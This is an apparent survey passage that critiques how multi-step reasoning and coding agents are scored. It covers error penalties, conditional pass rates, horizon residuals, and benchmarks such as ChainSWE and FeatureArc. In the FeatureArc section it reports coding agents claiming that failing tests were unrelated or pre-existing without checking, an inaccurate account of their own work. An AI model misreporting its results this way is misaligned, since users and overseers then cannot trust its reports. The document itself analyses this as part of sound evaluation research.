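H(t) is a running total of the risk of a first error at each step up to t. Zheng and colleagues estimated it from the solutions of the 14 models they tested. Since H(0) is zero, the penalty for an error at step 1 is always the full 5 points. The penalty shrinks for later errors and disappears after step 25.

Suppose the skeleton for the tank problem has three steps, and a model solves it in four. It writes 40 + 16t = 200, then 16t = 160, then t = 160/16, then t = 10. Only the first step contains a new mistake. If the judge accepts the other three, the calculation is:

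| Part of the score | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 × 3/4 | 7.50 |
| Length penalty | 4 × 1/3 × e^(1/3) | −1.86 |
| Early-error penalty | 5 × (1 − 0) | −5.00 |
| HCRS score | | 0.64 |

A judge who instead expected 8t = 160, as in the skeleton, would reject the later steps too, and the score would be 0.

The length penalty is severe. A flawless four-step solution to the same problem would score 8.14, and a flawless five-step solution would score 7. Any solution about 47% longer than its skeleton loses the full 3 points. Zheng and colleagues say the skeleton does not prescribe how a model should write its reasoning, but a model that shows more of its working can lose almost a third of its marks.

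It is unclear whether the early-error penalty measures fragility or assumes it. The formula deducts 5 points for every error at step 1, whether the error ruins the solution or the model corrects it two lines later. Zheng and colleagues defend the penalty with evidence that first errors are most common at steps 3 to 5, but this shows when errors happen, not how much damage they do. The data affect only how quickly the penalty shrinks after step 1. The researchers themselves chose the maximum penalty and decided to penalize earlier errors more heavily.

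Zheng and colleagues' comparison with human graders is inconclusive. The graders' rubric also deducted up to one point for an early error, and the researchers tuned the formula's constants to agree with human preferences, so some agreement was to be expected. Even so, adding the length and early-error penalties to a plain average of step marks raised the correlation with human scores only from 0.637 to 0.642 for the Gemini judge, and from 0.604 to 0.633 for a smaller model they had trained to mark steps.

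The two penalties together lowered each model's score by about 2.7 to 3.2 points. Part of that deduction is for length and part is a fixed amount for early mistakes, so its size is not simply a measure of how badly the models reason. The paper's summary compares the highest answer score, 5.8 out of 10, with the average combined score, 4.36, which gives 70% of the weight to HCRS and 30% to the final answer. Of 2,100 solutions, 996 had correct answers, so the average answer score was about 4.7, less than half a point above the average combined score.

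HCRS may still be useful for finding solutions to inspect. Of the 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 scored 3 or less. A solution with no invalid steps cannot score below 7, so the judge must have marked at least one step invalid in each of the 66. Zheng and colleagues call these lucky guesses, although some could be sound solutions in which the model corrected an early slip. To measure fragility directly, they could check whether a first error at step 1 is followed by a wrong answer more often than a first error at step 4.

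### Discounting a stage for the stages before it

Evaluators can also reduce the score of each later stage according to how well the earlier ones went. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, the engineering benchmark from the first section, does this for 696 problems with technical diagrams. An LLM judge gives each of eight stages a raw score out of 10, subtracting 2, 4, 7 or 10 points for each mistake. Some mistakes also act as *gates*, which cap the score whatever else is right. A formula whose units don't match, for example, limits its stage to 2. A program then adjusts the raw scores with a graph showing which stages depend on which:

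adjusted score = raw score × (average adjusted score of the stages it depends on)/10.

The calculation stage depends on the choice of equations and the logic of the solution. If those two stages have adjusted scores of 4 and 8, their average is 6, and a calculation with a raw score of 9 drops to 5.4 (9 × 0.6). Because the formula averages the earlier stages, a flawless calculation still earns 5 when the equations are completely wrong but the logic is perfect.

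If each stage depended only on the one before it, the discounts would multiply from stage to stage. With pass or fail marks, every stage after the first failure would get zero, so the average adjusted score would equal the number of stages passed before the first failure divided by the total number of stages. With partial marks, small losses would compound, so eight stages with raw scores of 9 out of 10 would average only 6.4 after adjustment.

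The choice of graph therefore greatly changes the result. On the same marked solutions, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 7.19 over the eight stages with no adjustment, 5.03 with the researchers' graph and 4.29 with a single chain.

Adjusted scores also make a poor stage profile. Here are four of Gemini's stages:

| Stage | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the diagram | 8.72 | 5.81 |
| Choosing equations | 8.14 | 5.48 |
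| Calculating | 4.34 | 2.74 |
| Final answer | 5.74 | 2.91 |

A developer who saw only the adjusted scores might decide to train the model to read diagrams better, even though it reads them well and lost the points because of errors in earlier stages. The raw scores indicate that the problem is in the calculations. The paper publishes both sets of scores, which avoids this mistake.

The adjustment may also penalize one error twice. The judge compares the final answer with the true value and deducts 7 points if it is off by more than 10%. A wrong equation usually causes an error that large, so the final answer's raw score is already lower before the discount for earlier stages applies. The discount is also weakly supported at the start of the graph, where scores for characterizing the problem feed into later stages but had a correlation of only 0.06 with raw scores for the final answer.

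In a small study, nine students preferred the adjusted score to a plain average in two-thirds of cases, which offers it limited support. The study also reports a correlation of 0.975 between the program's scores and human ones, but a high correlation was almost certain because the "human" scores were adjusted versions of the program's. The students only said whether each of the program's scores was too high or too low, and the researchers then moved it by at most 2 points.

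### Are all-or-nothing scores too harsh?

A joint score gives an answer with nine of ten fields correct the same mark as a blank answer. Whether this is too harsh depends on what someone will do with the answer. If a maintenance crew asks which transformers to inspect first, one wrong entry can send it to the wrong site. A developer who wants to know whether last month's training helped would learn more from a score that gives credit for the nine correct fields.

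The rule is unfair when the answer key is wrong, because a single bad entry can cause a perfect answer to fail. In the hotel conversation, the user accepted a suggestion to visit a church and the program recorded it, but the key left it out. The effect can be large, as when repairs to SciCode roughly quadrupled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score. A benchmark that uses a strict score therefore needs a much more accurate key than one that uses an average.

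The complaint that joint scores are uninformative near zero is easy to test with PowerBench's comparison questions:

| Model | Every field right | Average share of fields right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7% | 74.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 13.3% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.7% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.7% | 13.8% |
| Doubao Seed Evolving | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.0% | 6.1% |
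| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Four models tie at zero on the joint score, although Doubao gets 15 times as many fields right as Llama. The complaint is correct for these four, because the joint score can't distinguish them. Small differences just above zero also mean little. The percentages imply 150 questions, so Gemini's 2.0% is three correct answers and DeepSeek's 0.7% is one.

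Adding questions makes it easier to tell models apart, but many more are needed when success is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model succeeds twice as often as another, an evaluator needs roughly 80 questions per model if the true rates are 20% and 40%, and roughly 2,300 if they are 1% and 2%. On tasks that models almost never complete, partial credit can track progress with far fewer questions.

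A score of zero is still useful. If a model fails all 150 questions, its true success rate on such questions is probably below 2%, so nobody should rely on it to compare devices unsupervised. Doubao's field accuracy of 21.0% might hide this. Partial credit also can't predict which model will first produce complete answers. Gemini got fewer than half as many fields right as Doubao, but it answered three questions completely and Doubao answered none.

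At the high end of the scale, the choice between joint and field accuracy matters less. When GLM-5.3 reapplied fault rules, the two scores were less than a point apart, because a model that gets nearly every field right has few partly correct answers. The joint score adds the most information between these extremes, where models complete some tasks and make one or two mistakes in others.

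## What does a stage score mean when later stages inherit earlier errors?

When a model builds on its own work, a low score at a late stage can mean that the model is bad at that stage or that it started from an earlier error. To tell these apart, evaluators have to decide which attempts to count and what input the model gets at the start of the stage.

### Three ways to score one stage

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems like the tank problem, and an evaluator passes a stage only if its result is correct. The model sets up the right equation on 70 problems and derives the right expression on 63 of those. The evaluator then supplies the correct equation for all 100 problems, and the model derives the right expression on 85.

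| How the evaluator scores the derivation | Problems counted | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a checkpoint | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| After the model's own correct set-up | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| Over all attempts | 100 | 63 | 63% |

A developer deciding whether to train the model's algebra needs the first score. The second estimates how well the model will do if someone checks each equation and lets the model continue only when the equation is right. The third estimates how well it will do without those checks.

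The second score is the *conditional pass rate*, the share of attempts that pass a stage, counting only attempts that passed every earlier stage. It is higher than the checkpoint score here, although the model starts from a correct equation in both cases, probably because the 70 problems it set up correctly are easier. If the model got the same 63 right when starting from the checkpoint, it solved only 22 of the other 30, or 73%.

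Mixing up these scores can lead a developer to try to fix the wrong fault. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of cybersecurity agents, describes a test on which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing something from earlier in the task. Records of how far each attempt got showed that the model had mostly failed before there was anything to reuse.

### A hard stage that few attempts reach

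Jülg, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *DuoBench*, use conditional pass rates to evaluate programs that control a two-armed robot. In one of their eleven tasks, the robot has to grasp two blocks, join them, and attach the pair to a third block that doesn't move. A control program called ACT, which learned the task from 50 human demonstrations, attempted it 300 times in simulation. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

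| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Passed | Failed | Conditional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp both blocks | 300 | 138 | 162 | 46% |
| Join them | 138 | 8 | 130 | 6% |
| Attach them to the third block | 8 | 7 | 1 | 88% |

Joining the blocks is a better first target for training than the grasp, even though more attempts fail at the grasp than at any other stage. Of the attempts that reach each stage, a much larger share fail at joining. If training perfected the grasp and changed nothing else, the success rate would rise from 2.3% to about 5%, whereas perfecting only the joining would raise it to about 40%.

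Jülg and colleagues call the stage with the lowest conditional pass rate the *bottleneck*. In 17 of their 33 combinations of task and control program, the bottleneck was a stage where the robot had to get hold of something. A late stage's rate can be very uncertain, because few attempts reach it. The last stage above had 7 passes in 8 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 98% for its pass rate.

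Multiplying the three conditional rates gives the success rate for the whole task:

138/300 × 8/138 × 7/8 = 7/300, or 2.3%.

This works whether or not failures are independent, because each rate already accounts for the earlier stages. Multiplying the shares of all attempts that passed each stage (46%, 2.7% and 2.3%) would give 0.03%, which is too low because it counts early failures again at later stages. Ordinary stage scores only set limits on the joint score, as shown earlier. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the product of accurate step-by-step probabilities is 25% but the true chance of success is zero. This can happen when two steps each succeed half the time but never in the same attempt.

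### Predicting the whole task from its stages

The conditional pass rates from end-to-end runs always multiply to the success rate of those runs, so they can't show whether the whole task is harder than its parts. Testing that requires predicting the success rate from separate measurements. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose making this prediction from checkpoints.

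The evaluator first runs the agent on each stage from a correct starting state and records its pass rates, q₁ to qₙ. If the task requires every stage, and the checkpoints fit together as one route through it, the predicted success rate is

expected = q₁ × … × qₙ.

The same agent, with the same tools, then attempts the whole task. The *horizon residual* compares the two rates:

residual = log(expected/observed).

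The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the *nat*. A positive residual means the agent did worse on the whole task than its stage results predicted, and a negative one means it did better.

In the paper's example, a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when it starts from a checkpoint. Its predicted chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so it could fail most of these tasks without having any special weakness at long work. If it completed only 10% of them, the residual would be log(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41 nats, meaning it succeeded about a quarter as often as predicted.

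Evaluators can also divide the residual among the stages. If rᵢ is the conditional pass rate at stage i in the end-to-end runs, then

residual = log(q₁/r₁) + … + log(qₙ/rₙ).

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with contributions of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 from the four repairs, which correspond to these pass rates:

| Repair | From a checkpoint | In the full task, after the earlier repairs passed | Contribution |
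|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

### What the residual leaves open

The third repair has the largest gap, but an earlier repair may have caused it. The agent's first repair might pass its own tests and still omit a change that only the third repair needs. The agent would then fail at the third repair in the full task but succeed when started from the checkpoint, where the first repair is complete.

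The residual doesn't identify the cause either. A long record of earlier work may distract the model, its earlier edits may have damaged the files, or it may have lost track of the goal. To test one explanation, an evaluator has to change one thing and run the comparison again, for instance by clearing the conversation but keeping the files unchanged. Peng and colleagues recommend recalculating the prediction under the same change.

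Multiplying average stage scores can create a gap by itself, because the prediction is too low when some tasks are harder than others at every stage, as the earlier example of easy and hard problems showed. Peng and colleagues therefore multiply stage scores within each task before averaging over tasks.

The estimate is also imprecise when success is rare. With 100 attempts at each repair and 100 at the whole task, their approximate formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 2.0 nats around the estimate of 1.41, so the shortfall could be anywhere from a factor of 2.2 to 7.6. Most of this uncertainty comes from the whole-task attempts, only about ten of which succeed. If none succeeded, the formula would give no finite value.

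Two experiments from 2026 compared such predictions with real results and point in opposite directions. In *APIFlow-Bench*, agents use software services to work through chains of up to 20 linked tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when given them separately. That rate predicts that it would complete about 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%, a residual of about −0.73. Some of this gap may come from the grading, because an agent can pass a chain without passing every intermediate check that would count if it did the tasks separately. *APIFlow-Bench* suggests that genuine competence may explain the rest.

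*Planner-as-Router* (2026) tested a system that divides a job among several models. When the system used only frontier models, its predicted success rate was 43.1%, but its observed rate was 27.8%, a residual of about 0.44. The test was a small pilot that took its stage accuracies from 21 tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the other result. Neither result supports a general rule that success rates on long tasks are lower than predicted from the accuracy of each stage.

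### Fixing bugs on top of earlier fixes

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measures inherited errors in software maintenance. It uses 100 chains of real bugs, nearly all three bugs long, in which the fixes change overlapping code. In one version of the test, the agent starts each bug with the developers' fixes for all the earlier ones already in place. In the other, it starts with the code as its own earlier edits left it, and it continues to the next bug even after a failure.

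Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the conversation, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from the correct state and 36.5% on top of their own edits. Letting them keep the earlier conversation as well as the edited code made almost no difference, at 36.9%. GPT-5.5's results show where the drop occurs:

| Bug | From the correct state | On its own edits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% |
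| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

The two versions are identical at the first bug, and their scores there are nearly the same. The model did better on the later bugs when it started from correct code, so those bugs are not harder in themselves.

The share of chains with every bug fixed fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0% on average. The 20.0% figure comes from separate attempts at each bug, so it can serve as the prediction for the whole chain. The residual is then log(20.0/17.0), or only about 0.16 nats. The two results are compatible because the 36.5% figure covers all attempts, including those in chains where an earlier fix had already failed. A bad first fix can also make the second and third fixes fail. Those later failures lower the average for each bug, but they don't lower the share of fully fixed chains any further, because the chain had already failed at the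 first bug.

GPT-5.5 fixed every bug in about 23% of chains when it worked on its own edits. Together with the table, this implies that it fixed the third bug at least about half the time after fixing the first two, and at most about 13% of the time after failing to fix at least one of them. Some of that difference may be due to harder bugs in the chains with an early failure, rather than to inherited errors.

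Jin and colleagues also retested individual failures. In the simplest of the three conversation settings, agents failed 663 times at the second or third bug, and in 318 of those cases the same model fixed the bug when it started from the correct state. Some of these 318 failures may be due to chance, since a model that fixes a certain bug 60% of the time would fail one attempt and pass the next in 24% of pairs, even with identical code.

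When the researchers could trace such a failure to a single file, earlier omissions outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one. In one project, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two listed in the bug report. A test for a later bug then failed, even though the agent had correctly edited the right file for that bug. The agent may not have been careless in every case, because some later tests depend on requirements that weren't in the earlier bug reports.

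Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half the bugs from the correct state, so the 58.9% isn't an estimate of how often agents fix bugs in general. This selection made the effect of inherited code easier to see, because fewer failures came from bugs that were too hard.

### Longer projects and partial credit

The drop was larger in *SWE-Milestone*, by Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), which covers longer stretches of development. They divided the release histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of work such as an upgrade to a database library. Models generally scored 80% or more when they started each milestone from the project's correct code. When they had to build on their own code, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6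 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These scores give partial credit. *Recall* is the share of a milestone's required new tests that the agent gets to pass, and *precision* falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass. The score is their harmonic mean. An agent that passes 8 of 10 new tests and breaks 7 old ones scores about 66% without finishing the milestone. Gemini 3 Pro fully completed 13.37% of milestones while building on its own code, the highest share of any model. An evaluator therefore can't multiply the 80% scores to predict success on a whole project, or calculate a horizon residual from 80% and 38%.

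The high scores on separate milestones partly reflect how Deng and colleagues built the benchmark. They revised the written requirements over several rounds, after which strong models typically scored 80% to 90%. Unclear instructions are therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but the 80% is also not a neutral measure of how well agents do isolated work.

Throughout the projects, agents added features at a fairly steady rate, but regressions accumulated faster than the agents could repair them. An old test that keeps failing can lower the score at one milestone after another, much as one missed hotel request lowers joint goal accuracy at every later turn. The experiment used models from early 2026 or before, so the size of the drop may be out of date.

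### Revealing one answer at a time

A checkpoint usually tests one stage. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) instead tests everything from a given point onwards. A larger model divides a problem into steps and solves each one. If the model being tested fails the original problem, the researchers give it the answer to the first step, then the first two, and so on up to the second-last. The *minimum scaffolding level* is the smallest number of these answers the model needs to solve the problem.

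Suppose a model first answers 10 minutes to the tank problem. If it answers 20 once it has the correct equation, its level is 1. If it also needs the expression for t, its level is 2. If it still fails when only the calculation remains, the method classes the problem as unsolvable for that model.

Testing skills inside full problems can expose difficulties that separate tests of each skill miss. In problems about dates and times, converting units and adding durations were among the models' better skills when tested separately, but models often got stuck on them inside full problems. On problems about scheduling meetings, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 22% of the time when given the overlaps between people's schedules, and 44% of the time when also given the number of possible meeting slots.

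Models with similar overall scores can need different amounts of help. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B each solved about 32% of the date and time problems unaided. But when both were given every answer except the last on one group of 65 scheduling problems, Qwen still failed 23% and Granite failed 8%.

An and colleagues checked whether the extra text helped only by laying out the steps. When they replaced the revealed values with placeholders, accuracy on problems that the models had solved with help dropped from 100% to about 12%, so the models needed the values. But the method always reveals answers starting with the first, so it can't show whether the second answer alone would have been enough. Each revealed answer also gives the model another try, so some successes may be luck. All six models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current leading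 models.

### Whether later stages can recover

An early error doesn't have to spread if a later stage can work out the right value for itself. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 arithmetic word problems, which a model solved in four stages: extract the facts, set up the problem, compute, and format the answer. Each stage after the first saw only the message from the stage before. The researchers then added a false intermediate step and a wrong answer to the first stage's message, and varied how many later stages could also see the original problem.

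The results for Qwen3-14B were:

| Later stages that saw the original problem | Accuracy without the planted error | Accuracy with it | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 20.8% | 37% |
| The next stage only | 70.0% | 53.3% | 76% |
| All three | 86.7% | 60.0% | 69% |

In the tank problem, a later stage can correct the equation "40 + 16t = 200" only if it also receives the problem text, because the equation leaves out the leak that the text describes. In the experiment, blanking out all the words of the problem removed the benefit of including it, so the benefit did not come from the extra length of the prompt.

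Adding an inspector stage raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 61 percentage points when the inspector could see the problem, but changed no results when it couldn't. Passing along all the earlier messages was no substitute for the problem text, because those messages included the planted error.

Seeing the problem also helped when there was no planted error. Qwen3-14B gained 30 points without the error and 39 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a three-stage version, the benefit was clearly larger with the error on all four models tested. The planted error did not detectably hurt the performance of one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, in the main experiment. All four were fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, and Bu and colleagues planted only one type of error.

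The experiment shows that a score for resisting inherited errors depends on the set-up as well as the model. Without any planted error, Qwen3-14B solved 83.3% of the problems in a single prompt but only 56.7% in the strict four-stage set-up. Much of that drop came from withholding the question from the later stages.

### Who decides where a stage begins?

All these measurements depend on how researchers divide the task into stages. If Jülg and colleagues had treated grasping and joining the blocks as one stage, its pass rate would have been 2.7%, and readers could no longer see a separate problem with joining. The success rate for the whole task would still be 2.3%. Jülg and colleagues acknowledge that their stages are hand-crafted and reflect choices about which failures to emphasize.

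Two comparisons give some evidence of how much such choices vary. Deng and colleagues compared their automatic division of one scikit-learn release with a human one. People grouped changes by purpose, while the program followed dependencies in the code and often split changes with one purpose across several milestones. An and colleagues had a second model divide their problems independently. On average, 3.7 of the five most common sticking points matched, and most of the others were closely related skills.

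Counting an agent's actions instead wouldn't solve the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long record may reflect mistakes rather than a long task.

The choice of checkpoints can also bias the prediction. If a checkpoint includes the name of the file that contains a bug, the agent no longer has to find that file. Its pass rate from the checkpoint will then be too high to predict how it does on the full task, and the residual may be positive even if no error carried over. The same can happen if the agent gets an hour for each of four repairs when they are tested separately, but only one hour for all four in the full task. An agent may also solve an early stage in a valid way that doesn't fit the next checkpoint, so the measured stages couldn't all be part of one attempt.

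Peng and colleagues accept that there is no single correct way to divide a task into stages. They ask evaluators to declare the stages, the test for each stage, the checkpoints, the information the checkpoints reveal and the budgets before running the full task. This prevents anyone from choosing the division that gives the most striking result, but it doesn't ensure that the declared division is a good one. They also ask evaluators to repeat the calculation with several reasonable divisions and checkpoints. The evaluator can report a gap if the residual keeps the same sign throughout, but should otherwise report the range and draw no conclusion.

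The rule is sensible, but nobody yet knows how often a residual would pass it. The proposal includes no experiment, and Peng and colleagues found no earlier study that had followed the whole procedure. They say their case would be much weaker if the sign often changed for reasons no agreed rule could settle, or if compatible checkpoints proved too expensive to build.

The objection has less force when the stages existed before the evaluation. ChainSWE uses bugs that were reported separately and that developers had already fixed one after another, and FeatureArc follows successive changes from real project histories. The evaluators still chose which histories to include, but they didn't have to invent the boundaries between stages.

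## Do models really fail early?

"Models fail early" can mean that the first error in an attempt usually comes at an early stage, that an early error does more damage than a late one, or that early stages are harder than later ones for the attempts that reach them. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false.

If a model has a 20% chance of failing at each of the tank problem's three stages, then out of 100 attempts, about 20 will fail at the set-up, 16 of the remaining 80 at the derivation, and 13 of the remaining 64 at the calculation. First errors are most common at the set-up only because every attempt reaches it and fewer reach each later stage. An evaluator has to compare conditional pass rates to find out whether early stages are harder, and compare what happens after errors at different points to find out whether early errors do more damage.

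### Where coding agents first fail

FeatureArc, the benchmark in which coding agents extend one software feature through successive requests, has data on all three questions. Its 73 tasks have a total of 263 stages and come from 53 open-source projects in four programming languages. In one example, the agent first adds a command that starts a job and returns its identifier. It then adds a second command that calls the first and waits for the job to finish, and after that it extends the feature to accept uploaded files. If the first command returns the wrong identifier, the second can't work.

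At each stage, the agent gets a description of the new behaviour and a list of the exact names, inputs and error messages to use. One set of hidden tests checks the new behaviour and another checks that older behaviour still works. The agent passes the stage only if it passes both sets. Wang and colleagues ran ten agents on every task, for 730 runs in all.

The agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs and the final check of the whole feature in 28.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, passed 83.6% of first stages and 49.3% of final checks. The pass rate on the final check fell from 44.4% for tasks with two stages to 1.5% (two runs) for tasks with five or more.

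Most of the unsuccessful runs went wrong in the first two stages. The right-hand column below shows the expected result if a third of the runs that reached each stage failed there, given that only 57 tasks have a third stage and 34 have a fourth.

| Place of the first failure | Share of FeatureArc runs | With a constant failure rate of one third |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 36.2% | 33% |
| Second stage | 20.7% | 22% |
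| Later | 13.2% | about 18% |

The middle column omits 14 runs that failed a stage but still passed the final check. The two columns are similar, so the number of runs that reach each stage largely explains the early failures in FeatureArc.

The conditional pass rates support much the same conclusion. Among runs that had passed every earlier stage, pass rates at the second, third, and fourth or later stages ranged from 66.6% to 77.7%, with no downward trend. The first stage's pass rate was slightly lower, at 62.7%. But the runs that reach later stages without a failure come disproportionately from stronger agents and easier tasks, which raises the later rates. FeatureArc's results therefore can't show whether first stages are harder in themselves.

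### What a failure does to later stages

FeatureArc provides much stronger evidence that errors persist. Agents passed the next stage's new-behaviour tests 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, but only 22.6% of the time after failing one.

Some of this gap arises because hard tasks cause failures at both stages. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the gap shrank by only four points, with rates of 72.6% and 29.0%. Weaker agents are still more likely to have failed the previous stage, but the gap also appeared for each agent separately. Long specifications and shortened conversation histories made much less difference, about 5 to 6 points each.

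Three language models also read the records of the runs and voted on the cause of each failure. They attributed 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to a defect from an earlier stage. One of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 90 stages on the same question and agreed with the models on all of them.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not detect the earlier error. It detected the error in the other 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

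Agents got little warning from their own tests. After a failed stage, agents finished 713 stages with their own tests passing, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour. Counting all stages, not only those after a failure, agents finished 367 with one of their own tests failing. In 321 of these, the agent said that the failure was unrelated or had been there before, but it had run the same test on the code from the start of the stage to check in only 23 of them. Agents would probably recover more often with some feedback. Wang and colleagues describe four levels of delegation, and FeatureArc uses the one at which the user says nothing about earlier stages. At the other three, the user at least tells the agent that a stage failed.

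Whether an early failure lowers a score more than a late one depends on the scoring method. Once a run had failed a stage, an average of 85.1% of its remaining stages failed too. At that rate, a five-stage run would fail about 4.4 stages if its first failure came at stage one, and about 1.9 if it came at stage four. The early failure would therefore lower the average stage score much more.

Where a run first failed made almost no difference to whether the feature as a whole passed the final check. The published percentages imply that 272 runs failed the first stage and 8 of them (2.9%) recovered and passed the final check. Another 253 first failed at a later stage, and 6 of those (2.4%) recovered.

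### A wrong start or a late slip?

Two papers on mathematical reasoning seem to disagree about whether early or late errors do more harm. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that final accuracy is about 40% lower when the first step is wrong. *ASCoT* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that late errors are more harmful than early ones.

Liao and colleagues gave 60 AIME problems to two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, and collected 64 attempts at each problem. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, because that word often signals a change of approach. To grade the step, they cut the reasoning off there, made the model answer immediately, and classed the step as wrong if the answer was wrong. They left out problems that a model always or never solved.

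Under this rule, a first step can count as wrong without containing an error. A model might write the correct equation for a hard problem, then write "Alternatively" before getting far enough to answer. The 40% figure therefore partly measures how close the model already was to a solution. The gap appeared among both the harder problems (43%) and the easier ones (33%), so it doesn't come only from mixing easy problems with hard ones. But Liao and colleagues did not make the same comparison for later steps, so the result doesn't show that the first step matters most.

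They also altered a first step directly. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and had the model continue from the remaining text as if it were the model's own first step. They then repeated the test after changing the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

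This text comes first in the model's reasoning, but it summarizes a whole solution and the altered number is the result, so the error is at the last stage of the work. The equivalent in the tank problem would be to open with a complete derivation that ends in 160/8 = 21.

LaBoR, a benchmark in the same paper, gives a better estimate of how much accuracy models lose after a wrong start. Each of its 53 competition problems comes with a faulty opening written by the DeepSeek model, and the model being tested has to continue from it. Liao and colleagues kept only openings from which two DeepSeek models had failed to recover. Even so, most of the eight models they tested lost only 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points compared with starting afresh, and the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. The problems are so hard that the best model solved only 47.2% of them, which left less accuracy to lose. The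 losses are still much smaller than one might expect from the 40% correlation.

Zhang and colleagues compared errors at different positions. They took Qwen2.5-7B's correct solutions to GSM8K problems, planted one error in each, and had the model continue from there. A numeric error changed a number slightly, and a symbolic error replaced an operation with its inverse, such as multiplication with division.

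| Kind of error | Steps in the solution | Step with the error | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 4 | 2 | 95.75% | 81.11% | 14.64 |
| Numeric | 4 | 3 | 95.75% | 66.19% | 29.56 |
| Numeric | 4 | 4 | 95.75% | 44.06% | 51.69 |
| Symbolic | 2 | 2 | 98.85% | 54.88% | 43.97 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 2 | 96.19% | 78.28% | 17.91 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 3 | 96.19% | 39.41% | 56.78 |

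In solutions of the same length, later errors did more harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning as it goes on. A simpler explanation is that after an error in the last step, the model has almost nothing left to write except the answer. If someone changes the last line of the tank solution to t = 21, no later calculation can expose the mistake. The symbolic errors at step 2 fit this explanation, since they lowered scores by 44 points when step 2 was the last step but by only 18 when another step followed.

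The size of these drops is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The main table in the latest version gives a drop of 43.97 points for an error at the second of two steps, but an appendix still gives the first version's figure of 69.67%. For an error at the last of four steps, the appendix gives a drop of 80.80%, while the main table has only a numeric result, 51.69 points. Both sets of figures show more harm from later errors, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

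The two papers don't contradict each other. Liao and colleagues compared good openings with bad ones but did not test errors at different positions. Zhang and colleagues did test this, but never planted an error in step 1. The papers also used different models and problems. Reasoning models working on AIME problems write long solutions with several changes of approach, while Qwen2.5-7B usually solves a grade-school problem in a few lines.

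The kind of error probably matters too. A model can often correct a planted slip, which it did not make itself, by rereading the problem. Its own early error may come from a misunderstanding that it is likely to repeat when it rereads. Planted slips may therefore understate the harm of natural early errors, while the correlation in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* probably overstates it.

Both papers also applied their findings, and the results show that checking early steps and checking late ones can both be worthwhile. Liao and colleagues had a scoring model choose the best 16 of 64 openings, and the reasoning model finished only those. The most common answer among the 16 was about as accurate as the most common among all 64, with less than 30% of the computation. Zhang and colleagues built a correction method that examines late steps more strictly. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it scored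 86.9%, compared with 84.3% when it treated all steps equally.

### Earlier errors in longer problems

The constant failure rate that roughly fits FeatureArc doesn't fit every task. In *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) tested models on mazes described in text. The model reads a list of facts about rooms, locked doors and keys, then writes every action needed to reach the goal. An attempt succeeds only if the full sequence of actions matches the correct path.

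For a path of L actions, the success rate falls roughly as

e^(−L/L₀),

where L₀ is a constant for each model. It was 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so that model would complete about 37% of paths with 86 actions and 14% of paths with 171. A constant risk of about 1.2% per action would produce the same curve. Ramezanali and colleagues say that the curve suggests errors may build up somewhat independently from step to step.

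However, the positions of the first errors don't fit a constant risk per action. As paths got longer, models made more errors even on the earliest actions. An error at the fifth action, for example, was much more likely on a path of 80 actions than on one of 20, whereas a constant risk would make it equally likely on both. Adding irrelevant facts to the description also made first errors come earlier.

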